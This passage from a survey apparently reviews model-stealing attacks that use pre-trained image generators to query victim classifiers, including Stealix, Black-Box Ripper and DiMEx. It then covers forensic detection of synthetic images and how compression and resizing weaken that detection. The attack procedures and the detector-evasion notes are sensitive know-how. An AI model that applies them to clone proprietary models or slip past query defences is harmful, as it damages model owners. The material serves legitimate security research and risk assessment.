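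Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, generate far fewer images and make more use of the victim's predictions. They prompt the generator for a single object of the class in a realistic style against a clear background, and discard every image that the victim doesn't assign to the intended class. The remaining images tend to be clean, typical examples, so they add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to a chosen image and send the victim several noisy copies at each level. They stop when the victim's label changes, and add the copies from the earlier levels to the training set. Finally, they remove images for which the victim's probabilities are unusual for their class.

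For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the training set started with 250 generated images and 6,000 noisy copies. The victim had to classify all of them, so the attack took at least 62,500 queries. The clone reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with the victim's 88.7%, and agreed with the victim on 83.7% of test images. In a separate test, adding the noisy copies raised the clone's accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6%.

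Ye and colleagues argue that discarding images passes the victim's biases on to the clone. Discarding images also removes the most informative outputs. If the victim labels a generated cat as a dog, the attacker throws the image away, so the clone gets no direct example of that mistake. This may be one reason agreement was lower than the 89.4% reached by a clone trained on the victim's own data.

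Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the class names, but an attacker can also discover them. In *SODM*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) attacked an object detector, which locates and names each object in a picture. They submitted assorted images from the web and listed every category the detector reported with a confidence above 0.8. ChatGPT then wrote prompts for those categories, and Stable Diffusion generated the pictures. With 9,155 queries, the clone reached 90% of the victim's score on the standard measure of detection quality. The initial search uses real photographs, though they need not closely resemble the victim's training data.

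Generating images uses no queries to the victim, so an attacker can make many and have only some labelled. *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing* (Hondru and Ionescu, 2023) takes this approach. According to *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker generates a large set of images with a diffusion model, has the victim label a subset and trains the clone on it. The clone then helps to label the rest, with each image taking the label of its nearest neighbours.

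*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) applies a similar division to real images from a substitute dataset. A first model learns from the few images the victim has labelled. It then helps label the rest, and only labels above a confidence threshold are used for training. Such methods save queries if the first model labels images correctly, which is least likely when the query budget is very small.

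### Stealix: searching for the prompt

A class name can be a poor prompt. EuroSAT, for example, is a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, one of which is "Highway". A text-to-image model given that word will probably draw a road seen from the ground. Zhuang and colleagues designed Stealix for an attacker who doesn't use the class names and can't write good prompts, but has one real image of each class. The victim returns only hard labels.

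Stealix searches for prompts one class at a time. It keeps three collections of images for each class $c$. The seed collection holds the single real image, the positive collection holds synthetic images that the victim assigned to $c$, and the negative collection holds synthetic images made for $c$ that the victim assigned to a different class. Stealix derives each prompt from a triplet of images, one from each collection.

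To turn a triplet into a prompt, Stealix uses a vision-language model, OpenCLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers in a common space, so that a picture lies close to a fitting caption. The program starts from 16 random word pieces and changes them over 500 steps to minimise

$$L(p)=\sum_{x}\begin{cases}1-\cos\big(I(x),T(p)\big) & \text{if } V(x)=c\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\cos(I(x),T(p))\big) & \text{if } V(x)\neq c\end{cases}$$

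where $I(x)$ and $T(p)$ are the number lists for image and prompt, and the cosine measures how well they match. If the cosine is 0.3, an image from the right class contributes a loss of 0.7 and one from the wrong class contributes 0.3. The prompt therefore moves towards what the seed and the positive image have in common and away from the negative image.

Stable Diffusion then generates ten images from the prompt, and the victim labels them. The prompt's score, called prompt consistency, is the share of these images that the victim labels as $c$. The images join the positive or negative collection and later help train the clone, so the attacker uses no queries on scoring alone.

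A genetic algorithm chooses the next triplets. It keeps a population of ten, each scored by the prompt it yields. The best triplet passes unchanged to the next generation. To produce each of the others, the algorithm selects two parents, each the highest scorer among five triplets drawn at random. It swaps images between the parents to form a new triplet, then gives each image in it a 60% chance of being replaced by a random one from the collections. One generation takes 100 queries, so the budget of 500 per class allows five generations.

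One seed image for the class "person" in the PASCAL VOC dataset also showed a large dog. The first prompt contained the words "beagle" and "collie", Stable Diffusion generated images of dogs, and the prompt consistency was 0. With one of those images as the negative image, the next prompt no longer contained dog-related words, and its consistency was 1. Both prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words.

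Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on EuroSAT, CIFAR-10, PASCAL VOC and ten classes of DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of everyday objects, and each picture is labelled by its largest object. They compared Stealix with Real Guidance, which uses the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and with DA-Fusion, which learns a prompt from the seed image without querying the victim model. Every attack had 500 queries per class except DFME, which had 2 million.

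| Source of the queries | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| DA-Fusion | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Real Guidance | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Hondru and Ionescu's attack | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated public images | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| Victim's own training images | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
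| *Accuracy of the victim* | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

Stealix outperformed the other attacks on every dataset. On PASCAL VOC it also outperformed a clone trained on the victim's own images, although that clone had only about 73 images per class and Stealix generated 500. Hondru and Ionescu's attack started from the same kind of images as Real Guidance and labelled many more of them, but it was clearly better than Real Guidance only on PASCAL VOC, by less than two points. With so few queries, the clone may have been too weak to correctly label the images that the victim had not labelled.

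DFME was restricted to hard labels and to pixel values rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Without these restrictions, it reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10, close to the result Truong and colleagues reported. On EuroSAT it reached only 19.0% even without them, so a pre-trained generator made a large difference there.

The row for unrelated images is a less fair test of its method. Zhuang and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 victim with satellite images and the other three victims with CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had used ImageNet, which is much more varied. Even so, querying with the small CIFAR-10 pictures outperformed every prompt-based attack except Stealix on DomainNet. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that an attacker with ordinary web photographs could do as well as Stealix on everyday objects.

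Searching over prompts helps more on some datasets than on others. When Zhuang and colleagues optimised each prompt from the seed image alone, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 33.8% on CIFAR-10 but only from 65.9% to 60.1% on EuroSAT. To imitate a human attacker, they also gave a second vision-language model the EuroSAT seed images and class names and asked it for prompts. It produced reasonable prompts that included aerial and satellite views, but the clone reached only 55.2% accuracy. For the "Residential" class, "an aerial view of a residential area" had a prompt consistency of 8.8%, compared with 71.0% for the prompt Stealix found.

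Prompt consistency is meant to estimate how closely the synthetic images resemble the victim's training data, which the attacker can't see. Zhuang and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of images as represented in the victim's last internal layer. Prompts with higher consistency gave smaller distances on all four datasets, with rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.88.

A high score isn't enough, however, because a prompt can get one by producing ten nearly identical images of an easily recognized cat. Real Guidance scored about as well as Stealix on CIFAR-10, but its clone was 22 points less accurate. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gap to the diversity of the images. Stealix's synthetic images scored 0.76 for how much of the victim's data they covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Real Guidance's scored 0.40. This agrees with the tests of QEDG, in which the loss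 that spread out the images helped far more than the loss that moved them toward the decision boundary.

High consistency also has a drawback, because a victim that almost always returns the class the attacker intended gives the attacker almost no information. Stealix came close to 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, so the attacker could label those images without the victim.

Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a publicly available classifier of sexual content whose developers had trained it on private data. The classifier labeled 92.0% of 200 test images correctly. With 1,000 queries and one real image per class, the Stealix clone reached 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Real Guidance stayed at 50.0% because it failed to produce any "not safe" images. The attack can therefore work on a classifier the researchers did not train, although the small test set leaves a margin of error of several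 percentage points.

### Searching the generator's latent space

An attacker can also leave words out and search the codes directly. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, did this before large text-to-image models existed. They trained a GAN on public images unrelated to the victim's classes and then kept it fixed. To make a training image for class $y$, they looked for a code $v$ that minimises

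$$\sum_{i}\big(V_i(G(v))-y_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. If the chosen class is "cat" and the victim returns cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05, the sum is 0.155. A perfectly confident "cat" would give zero.

The evolutionary search starts with a population of random codes, keeps the few with the smallest sums, and replaces the rest with copies of those few plus random noise. It repeats this until one code's sum falls below a threshold. The clone is then trained on the resulting image and the victim's probabilities. Each candidate requires a query, and the attack doesn't limit the number of queries because Bărbălău and colleagues wanted the most accurate clone, however many queries it took.

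One set of experiments used a GAN trained on progressively fewer classes of CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 victim that had 82.5% accuracy. For comparison, clones were also trained directly on those CIFAR-100 images.

| CIFAR-100 classes available | Black-Box Ripper | Images used directly |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| 40 | 76.5% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| 6 | 69.9% | 36.4% |

The search added less than five points with 90 classes and more than thirty with six. A generator trained on very few classes can therefore still produce useful queries if the attacker searches its codes well. Some of the gain may come simply from the fact that a GAN can supply unlimited images.

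QUDA, a 2023 attack by Lin and colleagues, moved towards limited query budgets and hard labels. Wang and Luan describe it as combining weak generative priors with deep reinforcement learning. Weak generative priors are generators that only roughly capture what images look like, and in deep reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward.

DiMEx, introduced in January 2026, uses Stable Diffusion to find images the victim classifier is uncertain about. Stable Diffusion's latent code has $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ numbers, too many to search efficiently with few queries. DiMEx therefore draws a random matrix $A$ once and searches only codes of the form $z=A\theta$, where $\theta$ is a much shorter list of numbers. This can work if many directions in the latent space lead to equally useful images, so that a random subspace contains some of these images.

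Within the slice, DiMEx uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the value of the function at untried points and how uncertain each prediction is. The program picks a promising or poorly known point, evaluates the function there and updates its predictions. The function in this case is the entropy of the victim's answer:

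$$H(z)=-\sum_i V_i(G(z))\,\log V_i(G(z))$$

Entropy is highest when the victim gives all the classes the same probability. For each point it picks, the program adds small random changes to the code, decodes the resulting cloud of codes into images, and has the victim label them. The clone trains on all of these labeled images, which is meant to help it learn how the victim's answers change around the point.

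This objective needs soft labels. For the answer with cat at 0.70, dog at 0.25 and fox at 0.05, the entropy is 0.75 with natural logarithms. If the service returns only "cat", the attacker has to treat it as a probability of 1, which makes the entropy zero. Every other hard label also gives zero, so the Gaussian process has nothing to learn from. Yet the paper reports results for a setting in which the victim returns only the top class. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, the search with hard labels was little more than random exploration of the slice. An attacker could estimate the victim's uncertainty from the mix of labels within each cloud, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

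The results give the agreement between clone and victim at three budgets. With hard labels, they were as follows.

| Victim's dataset | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| STL-10 | DiMEx | 45.2% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
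| | DFME | 12.4% | 35.6% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| | DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

STL-10 has ten classes of objects in larger pictures, 96 pixels square. At 2,000 queries, DiMEx leads by 15 points or more on all four datasets. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken it on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and has almost caught up on STL-10. We would expect this if the pre-trained generator mainly helps by avoiding a slow start. On CIFAR-100, however, DiMEx is still 19 points ahead, perhaps because a generator trained from scratch needs many more queries to cover a hundred classes. The size of these leads is uncertain, since DFME's scores with hard labels are far higher than other papers report with many more queries.

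Public photographs from ImageNet did better than DFME at 2,000 queries on all four datasets. They gave 45.2% agreement on SVHN and 41.5% on STL-10, both less than seven points behind DiMEx. At small query budgets, an attacker can therefore get much of DiMEx's advantage over DFME by using varied photographs. With soft labels, for which the entropy search is properly defined, DiMEx reached 65.4% on SVHN and 58.3% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries, and its lead over the photographs grew to 14 and 17 points. The same paper proposes a defence that checks a client's successive queries for a steady drift.

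### Whether a pre-trained generator is data-free

The papers on these attacks call them data-free, or say that the attacker needs no training data, but the attackers start with very different information. Shi and colleagues' attacker has the class names, Zhuang and colleagues' has one real image per class, and Bărbălău and colleagues' has thousands of CIFAR-100 photographs. The first two also rely on a generator trained on a vast number of web images. None of the attacks in this section would count as data-free by the standard of Beetham and colleagues, who denied DFMS-HL that label because it used computer-drawn triangles and circles.

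There is a practical case for the looser use of "data-free". Stable Diffusion is free, and the attacker doesn't have to collect, store or license any images. A company assessing its risks needs to know what an outsider with a laptop and an internet connection can do, and that outsider can use the generator.

The objection to the label "data-free" is that it obscures where the clone's ability comes from. Ye and colleagues justify their attack by noting that DALL-E's developers used 400 million captioned images from the internet, which very probably cover the subject of the victim's training data. The accuracy of a classifier trained without querying the victim shows how much this coverage matters. Zhuang and colleagues measured this accuracy for DA-Fusion, and Shi and colleagues measured it for their own attack.

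| Attack and victim's dataset | No queries | With queries | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 87.86% | 200,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 45.5% | 60.51% | 150,000 |
| DA-Fusion, EuroSAT | 29.9% | 59.0% | 5,000 |
| DA-Fusion, DomainNet | 17.9% | 28.4% | 5,000 |
| DA-Fusion, CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 26.7% | 5,000 |
| DA-Fusion, PASCAL VOC | 10.7% | 16.4% | 10,000 |

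Zhuang and colleagues conclude that stealing remains essential even for an attacker with one image per class. That holds for EuroSAT, where the victim's answers almost doubled the accuracy, but not for CIFAR-10 in general. DA-Fusion reached 18.9% accuracy with 5,000 variations on ten photographs, whereas Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% with 200,000 images generated from class names. An attacker can name classes such as cats and lorries by looking at the ten seed images, so forbidding class names is artificial for CIFAR-10, though it makes sense for obscure categories.

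The label "data-free" is most misleading when a paper compares attacks with and without a pre-trained generator at the same small query budget. Shi and colleagues report a lead of about 69 points on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries over the best attack with an untrained generator. Their clone would have had nearly the same lead with no queries, so the figure mostly reflects Stable Diffusion's contribution and only slightly the attack's query efficiency.

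### Images that the generator hardly knows

A pre-trained generator should be less useful against classifiers of medical scans or photographs of faulty machine parts, because its training data may include few such images. *DiMEx* cites medical and industrial imaging as fields where public images are unavailable, but its tests cover house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the most direct test, on two medical datasets. PatchCamelyon contains small images of tissue that the victim classifies as benign or tumour. RetinaMNIST contains photographs of the back of the eye, which the victim sorts into five grades of diabetic eye disease. The budget was again 500 queries per class, except for DFME.

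| Source of the queries | PatchCamelyon | RetinaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |
| DA-Fusion | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Victim's own training images | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| *Accuracy of the victim* | 91.2% | 61.7% |

On the tissue patches, where guessing gives 50%, the Stealix clone scored 12 points above chance and the victim scored 41 above. Searching for prompts added almost nothing, since plain class names scored within half a point of the searched prompts. Stable Diffusion's images of retinas were visibly poor. The Stealix clone still reached 0.94 of the victim's accuracy on RetinaMNIST, but this is weak evidence about the generator, because a clone trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles reached 0.91. The victim's own accuracy was low, so good and bad clones could differ only slightly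 in their scores.

The EuroSAT results show that unusual images aren't necessarily missing from a generator's training data. Satellite pictures differ from most photographs, but Stable Diffusion was evidently trained on enough of them for Stealix to find prompts that produced them. A better prompt search helps when the generator can produce images of a subject but the class name alone doesn't elicit them. For tissue patches, Stable Diffusion could apparently produce few suitable images for the search to find.

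Ye and colleagues report much better results on a medical task. Their victim separated melanoma from harmless skin marks with 92.3% accuracy, and the clone reached 90.1%. However, this victim was easier to clone than it sounds. They had shrunk the images to 32 pixels square, and a clone trained on the victim's answers to random noise already reached 82.3%. A clone trained on the generated pictures alone reached 81.6%, slightly less than with noise. The other 8.5 points came from adding noise to those pictures and querying the victim again, so the experiment gives no evidence that what the generator had learned about skin disease was useful on its own.

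They also built a private dataset, PET, from frames of ten videos of dogs, cats and birds, to test the attack on images that no generator had been trained on. The clone reached 86.1% accuracy. The frames may well have been new to Stable Diffusion, but dogs, cats and birds are among the most common subjects in its training data. The test therefore shows that the generator need not have been trained on the victim's training images, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on a subject that is rare in the generator's training data.

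## Image forensics: why synthetic queries carry artifacts

To reject synthetic queries, a service has to recognise them from the images themselves. Image forensics, the study of where an image came from and whether anyone has altered it, offers two kinds of evidence. One is content that no photograph would show. The other is low-level marks, such as faint regularities among neighbouring pixels, which can remain even when the image looks real.

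Generators that an attacker trains from scratch tend to produce both unrealistic content and low-level marks, because they are trained to find images on which the clone and the target classifier disagree, and this objective doesn't reward realism or the removal of the marks. Stable Diffusion produces recognizable images of cats, so a detector has to rely mainly on the low-level marks.

### How enlargement copies the spectrum

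Low-level marks are easiest to see in an image's spectrum. The discrete Fourier transform writes a row of $N$ pixel values $x(0),\dots,x(N-1)$ as a sum of waves, and

$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

gives the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles across the row. The fastest wave, at $k=N/2$, alternates from one pixel to the next, and larger values of $k$ repeat the slower waves in mirror image. Low frequencies describe gradual changes of colour, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, according to earlier work that Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, cite. Detail ten times finer therefore has about a hundredth of the power, and any extra power at high frequencies stands out.

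An image generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps, usually doubling the width and height each time. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Transposed convolution inserts zeros between the numbers, then applies a filter with learned weights, which replaces each number with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The other method fills the gaps by interpolation before applying a learned filter. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, point out that nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each number into the gap beside it, is equivalent to inserting zeros and applying a filter with fixed weights.

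They then work out what the zeros do to the spectrum. Let $x'(2n)=x(n)$ and $x'(2n+1)=0$, so that there are now $2N$ samples. The zeros add nothing to the sum, which leaves

$$X'(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

For $k<N$ this is $X(k)$. Replacing $k$ with $k+N$ multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi i n}$, which equals 1, so $X'(k+N)=X(k)$ and the new spectrum contains the old one twice. The average brightness, at $k=0$, reappears at $k=N$, the highest frequency that $2N$ samples can represent.

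The simplest example is the constant signal 1, 1, whose spectrum is 2, 0. Inserting a zero after each value gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which in an image turns a flat patch of colour into the finest possible stripes. The spectrum becomes 2, 0, 2, 0. The third entry belongs to the fastest possible wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, and has as much energy as the entry at frequency zero.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation fixes this case completely because it turns 1, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. It works less well when the signal varies. The table shows the result of doubling the length of one slow wave, 1, 0, −1, 0.

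| Method of enlargement | Result | Energy of the unwanted copy, relative to the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros only | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 17% |
| Linear interpolation | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 3% |
| Ideal filter | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0% |

Linear interpolation, which fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, removes most of the copy. But it also removes 27% of the energy the wave should have, which blurs the signal. An ideal filter avoids both faults, but it must use every sample in the row, and generators mostly use filters three pixels wide.

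Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, observed both faults in a simple network trained to restore photographs shrunk by half. The restored pictures had far too much high-frequency energy when the network used transposed convolution, and too little when it used interpolation.

In a two-dimensional image, the spectral copies created by upsampling form a grid in the spectrum and can appear as a checkerboard in the picture. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height in faces from a generator that used two transposed convolutions. The learned filters that follow upsampling could in principle remove the copies, but training may not find filters that do. A filter that removes too much blurs the image, which is also a sign that it is synthetic.

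### From spectra to detectors

Zhang and colleagues used this analysis to build a detector. They trained one classifier on the pixels of real horse photographs and of fake ones that CycleGAN, a GAN, had made from pictures of zebras. They trained another on the spectra of the same images. Across 14 categories of CycleGAN images, most of them new to the classifiers, the pixel classifier averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum classifier 92.9%. They also trained a spectrum classifier without any CycleGAN fakes, using real horse photographs and copies of them passed through a generator of similar construction. Its accuracy was 94.0%, which is good evidence that the artifacts come from the generator's construction and not from the content of the images.

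The same experiments showed that such a detector can fail on images enlarged by a method it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained on images from transposed convolution scored 54.0% on images from nearest-neighbour enlargement, where guessing gives about 50%. Training on both kinds raised accuracy above 93% on each. The original spectrum classifier scored only 50.3% on images from GauGAN, which enlarges its images with five nearest-neighbour steps.

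Frank and colleagues compared real faces with faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN, at 1,024 pixels square. A linear classifier told them apart with 75.78% accuracy using pixels and 100% using frequencies. The researchers then trained three StyleGANs on bedrooms at 256 pixels square, each with a different enlargement method. The linear frequency classifier detected generated images with 98.24% accuracy when the method was nearest-neighbour, which copies pixels, and with 85.96% and 84.20% accuracy when smoother filters followed the copying. A small neural network still separated all three kinds from photographs perfectly, so the smoother filters had weakened the artifacts but not removed them.

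Durall and colleagues reduced each image to a single curve showing the average power at each frequency, regardless of direction. A standard classifier trained on these curves reached up to 100% accuracy on public collections of fake faces. All three studies mostly tested detectors on generators resembling those in the training set, but an attacker's generator may not resemble the ones a service used to train its detector.

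### Unfamiliar generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half real and half from ProGAN, and randomly blurred or compressed some of them during training. The classifier also recognised images from ten other generators and photo-processing networks, with an average precision of about 93% across all eleven, including ProGAN. But Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, found that the detectors of the time were not robust enough for images from unknown sources.

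Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and it can be high even if both sets of scores lie on the same side of the threshold. A service has to choose its threshold before it has seen the attacker's generator, so accuracy at a fixed threshold is the more useful measure. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues' method had an average precision of 92.2% on GauGAN images but an accuracy of 63.9%.

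That comparison comes from *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own method, NPR, checks for traces of enlargement between neighbouring pixels. It divides the image into two-by-two blocks of pixels and subtracts the first pixel's value from all four, so a block with brightness values 120, 121, 119 and 120 becomes 0, 1, −1 and 0. Nearest-neighbour doubling makes the four values equal before the last filters run. Those filters use the same weights everywhere, so the small differences left after subtraction follow a pattern. A classifier then learns the pattern from these differences, which contain little of the picture's content.

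An earlier method from the same group, which Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning on Gradients*, removes content in another way. LGrad passes the image through a fixed network $M$ that someone has already trained for another task, adds up the outputs, and computes how the total changes with each pixel:

$$G=\frac{\partial \sum_j M_j(I)}{\partial I}$$

The detector learns from the gradients $G$ instead of from the image $I$. A pixel detector trained only on ProGAN faces was 64.2% accurate on StyleGAN2 faces. Using gradients raised accuracy to 99.2% when they came from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, but only to 68.2% when they came from VGG16, an ordinary image classifier.

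The table gives accuracies from the NPR comparison, in which every detector had learned from ProGAN images. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Detector | Eight older generators | Eight diffusion models | Newer or slower diffusion models | All 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 67.1% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| Frank and colleagues | 78.9% | 46.0% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Durall and colleagues | 67.7% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
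| LGrad | 86.1% | 88.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| NPR | 92.5% | 95.3% | 80.1% | 92.2% |

The spectral detectors that had worked almost perfectly on familiar GANs were useless on diffusion images. NPR generalised much better. It was trained only on GAN images, yet it still recognised Stable Diffusion's, which suggests that the two kinds of generator share some local marks. Its lead on the older generators is probably slightly overstated, because the version in the table was the best of twelve tried on that same test set. In the fourth column, which includes the commercial services Midjourney and DALL-E as well as diffusion models that took 1,000 steps per image, NPR was wrong about one time in five.

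Accuracy on an even mix of real and fake images is also a poor measure of false alarms. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) instead fixed the false positive rate at 1% and measured the share of fakes each detector caught. The best detector caught 99.7% of GAN images and 25.7% of images from five diffusion models. It caught only 1.1% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, about the same as the 1% of real images it flagged.

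Training on diffusion images largely solved the problem in Ricker and colleagues' tests. A detector trained only on images from ADM, one of the five diffusion models, caught more than 90% of the images from each of the others. Detectors trained on diffusion images also recognised GAN images, but detectors trained on GAN images failed to recognise diffusion images. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen generators trained on the same collection of bedroom images, which made the comparison cleaner but the task easier than it would be for a deployed service.

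### Why diffusion models leave different marks

A GAN builds its image through a series of enlargements, while a diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts at full size. The diffusion model's network usually has enlargement steps too, but at each pass it outputs an estimate of the noise. Images from such a model often lack the grid seen in GAN images. *DeepfakeBench* (2023) reports a noticeable checkerboard in GAN spectra and fewer artifacts in diffusion spectra.

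What pixel-based models tend to get wrong is the finest detail, and the training procedure offers an explanation. After $t$ steps of adding noise, the training image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0. The noise has the same power at every frequency, but the photograph has little power at high frequencies, so the noise hides fine texture long before it hides large shapes. In generation the order reverses, and the model adds fine texture only in the last steps, when little noise remains. Training minimises the average error of the predicted noise over all steps. Ricker and colleagues found that the models they studied underestimate high frequencies, and they blame this objective for favouring how good an image looks over exact reproduction of its fine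 detail.

In latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, artifacts can also come from the separate decoder, which enlarges the finished latent code into an image much as a GAN does. *DiffusionFace* (2024) found visible artifacts in the average spectrum of faces from a latent diffusion model, while several pixel-based models differed from real faces at high frequencies. Yet faces that Stable Diffusion generated from text were among the closest to real ones, although it also has a decoder. Evidently, an average spectrum can look clean even when local relations between pixels still reveal the generator, as NPR showed.

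The remaining differences can be small. In *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025), the spectral features of diffusion images and the training images had a similarity above 0.95 out of 1, except in some high-frequency components. *The Cat and Mouse Game* (2024) cites a warning that detectors relying only on high-frequency differences are fragile, because minor changes to a generator can reduce those differences.

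Recent detectors often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and look for differences in its internal features. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that these networks detect traces at low to middle frequencies. The picture's content dominates those frequencies, so ordinary filters can't isolate the traces. This makes the traces hard to display or explain, but perhaps also harder for an attacker to remove without changing the picture.

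Unfamiliar generators remain the main difficulty. *Secret Lies in Color* (2025) reports that methods that do well on existing benchmarks still struggle with the latest generators and with new kinds of image. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, argue that fine-tuning a foundation model on known fakes damages the general knowledge it needs to recognise unknown ones. They leave the model's weights unchanged and measure how far an image departs from real photographs. This approach is attractive for a service because it has plenty of its customers' images but none from future generators.

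### Compression, resizing and very small images

Compression discards fine detail and resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so both damage the marks that enlargement leaves. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier fell from 92.9% to 48.1% after JPEG compression and to 74.8% after resizing. Retraining on altered images raised it to 89.3% on compressed images and 97.3% on resized ones. However, by their description of the compression test, they compressed only the fakes, so the retrained classifier may partly have learned to recognise compression. If they also resized only the fakes, a similar effect would explain why the retrained classifier was more accurate on resized images than the original classifier was on unaltered ones.

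Frank and colleagues tested a network that classified images as real or as the output of one of four GANs. It was 99.64% accurate on unaltered bedroom images. Accuracy fell to 71.86% when they compressed about half of the images, and to 48.99% when they added noise to half, roughly what it would be if the network misclassified every noisy image. Training on altered images raised these scores to 94.83% and 89.56%. Ricker and colleagues report that compression and blurring impair detection of diffusion images more than detection of GAN images, and *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports that detection performance drops significantly after the resizing and compression that social networks apply.

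These alterations require no extra queries. An attacker who sends Stable Diffusion images and records hard labels can compress each image before sending it, and the victim model will usually still classify a cat correctly. An attacker who estimates gradients has less freedom to alter the images, because the method depends on pixel changes that compression would erase.

Many stealing experiments use victims that accept only 32×32-pixel images, much smaller than the pictures in most forensic tests. An attacker with a pre-trained generator has to shrink its output to that size, as Shi and colleagues did. If Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges a code 64 samples wide into a picture 512 pixels wide, the spectral copies it creates lie above 32 cycles per row, the most that 64 samples can hold. A row of 32 pixels holds at most 16 cycles, so software that filters out higher frequencies before shrinking,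 as good software does, removes all the copies.

This calculation treats the decoder as a series of simple filters, but a real decoder also has operations that can move energy between frequencies. Shrinking an image by keeping only every sixteenth pixel would also fold high frequencies into low ones. Still, the calculation gives a strong reason to doubt that detection rates for full-sized diffusion images apply to the tiny versions that a CIFAR-10 victim receives. The low- and middle-frequency traces that foundation models detect would survive shrinking better only if they lie below 16 cycles across the image, a small part of the range in a picture 512 pixels wide.

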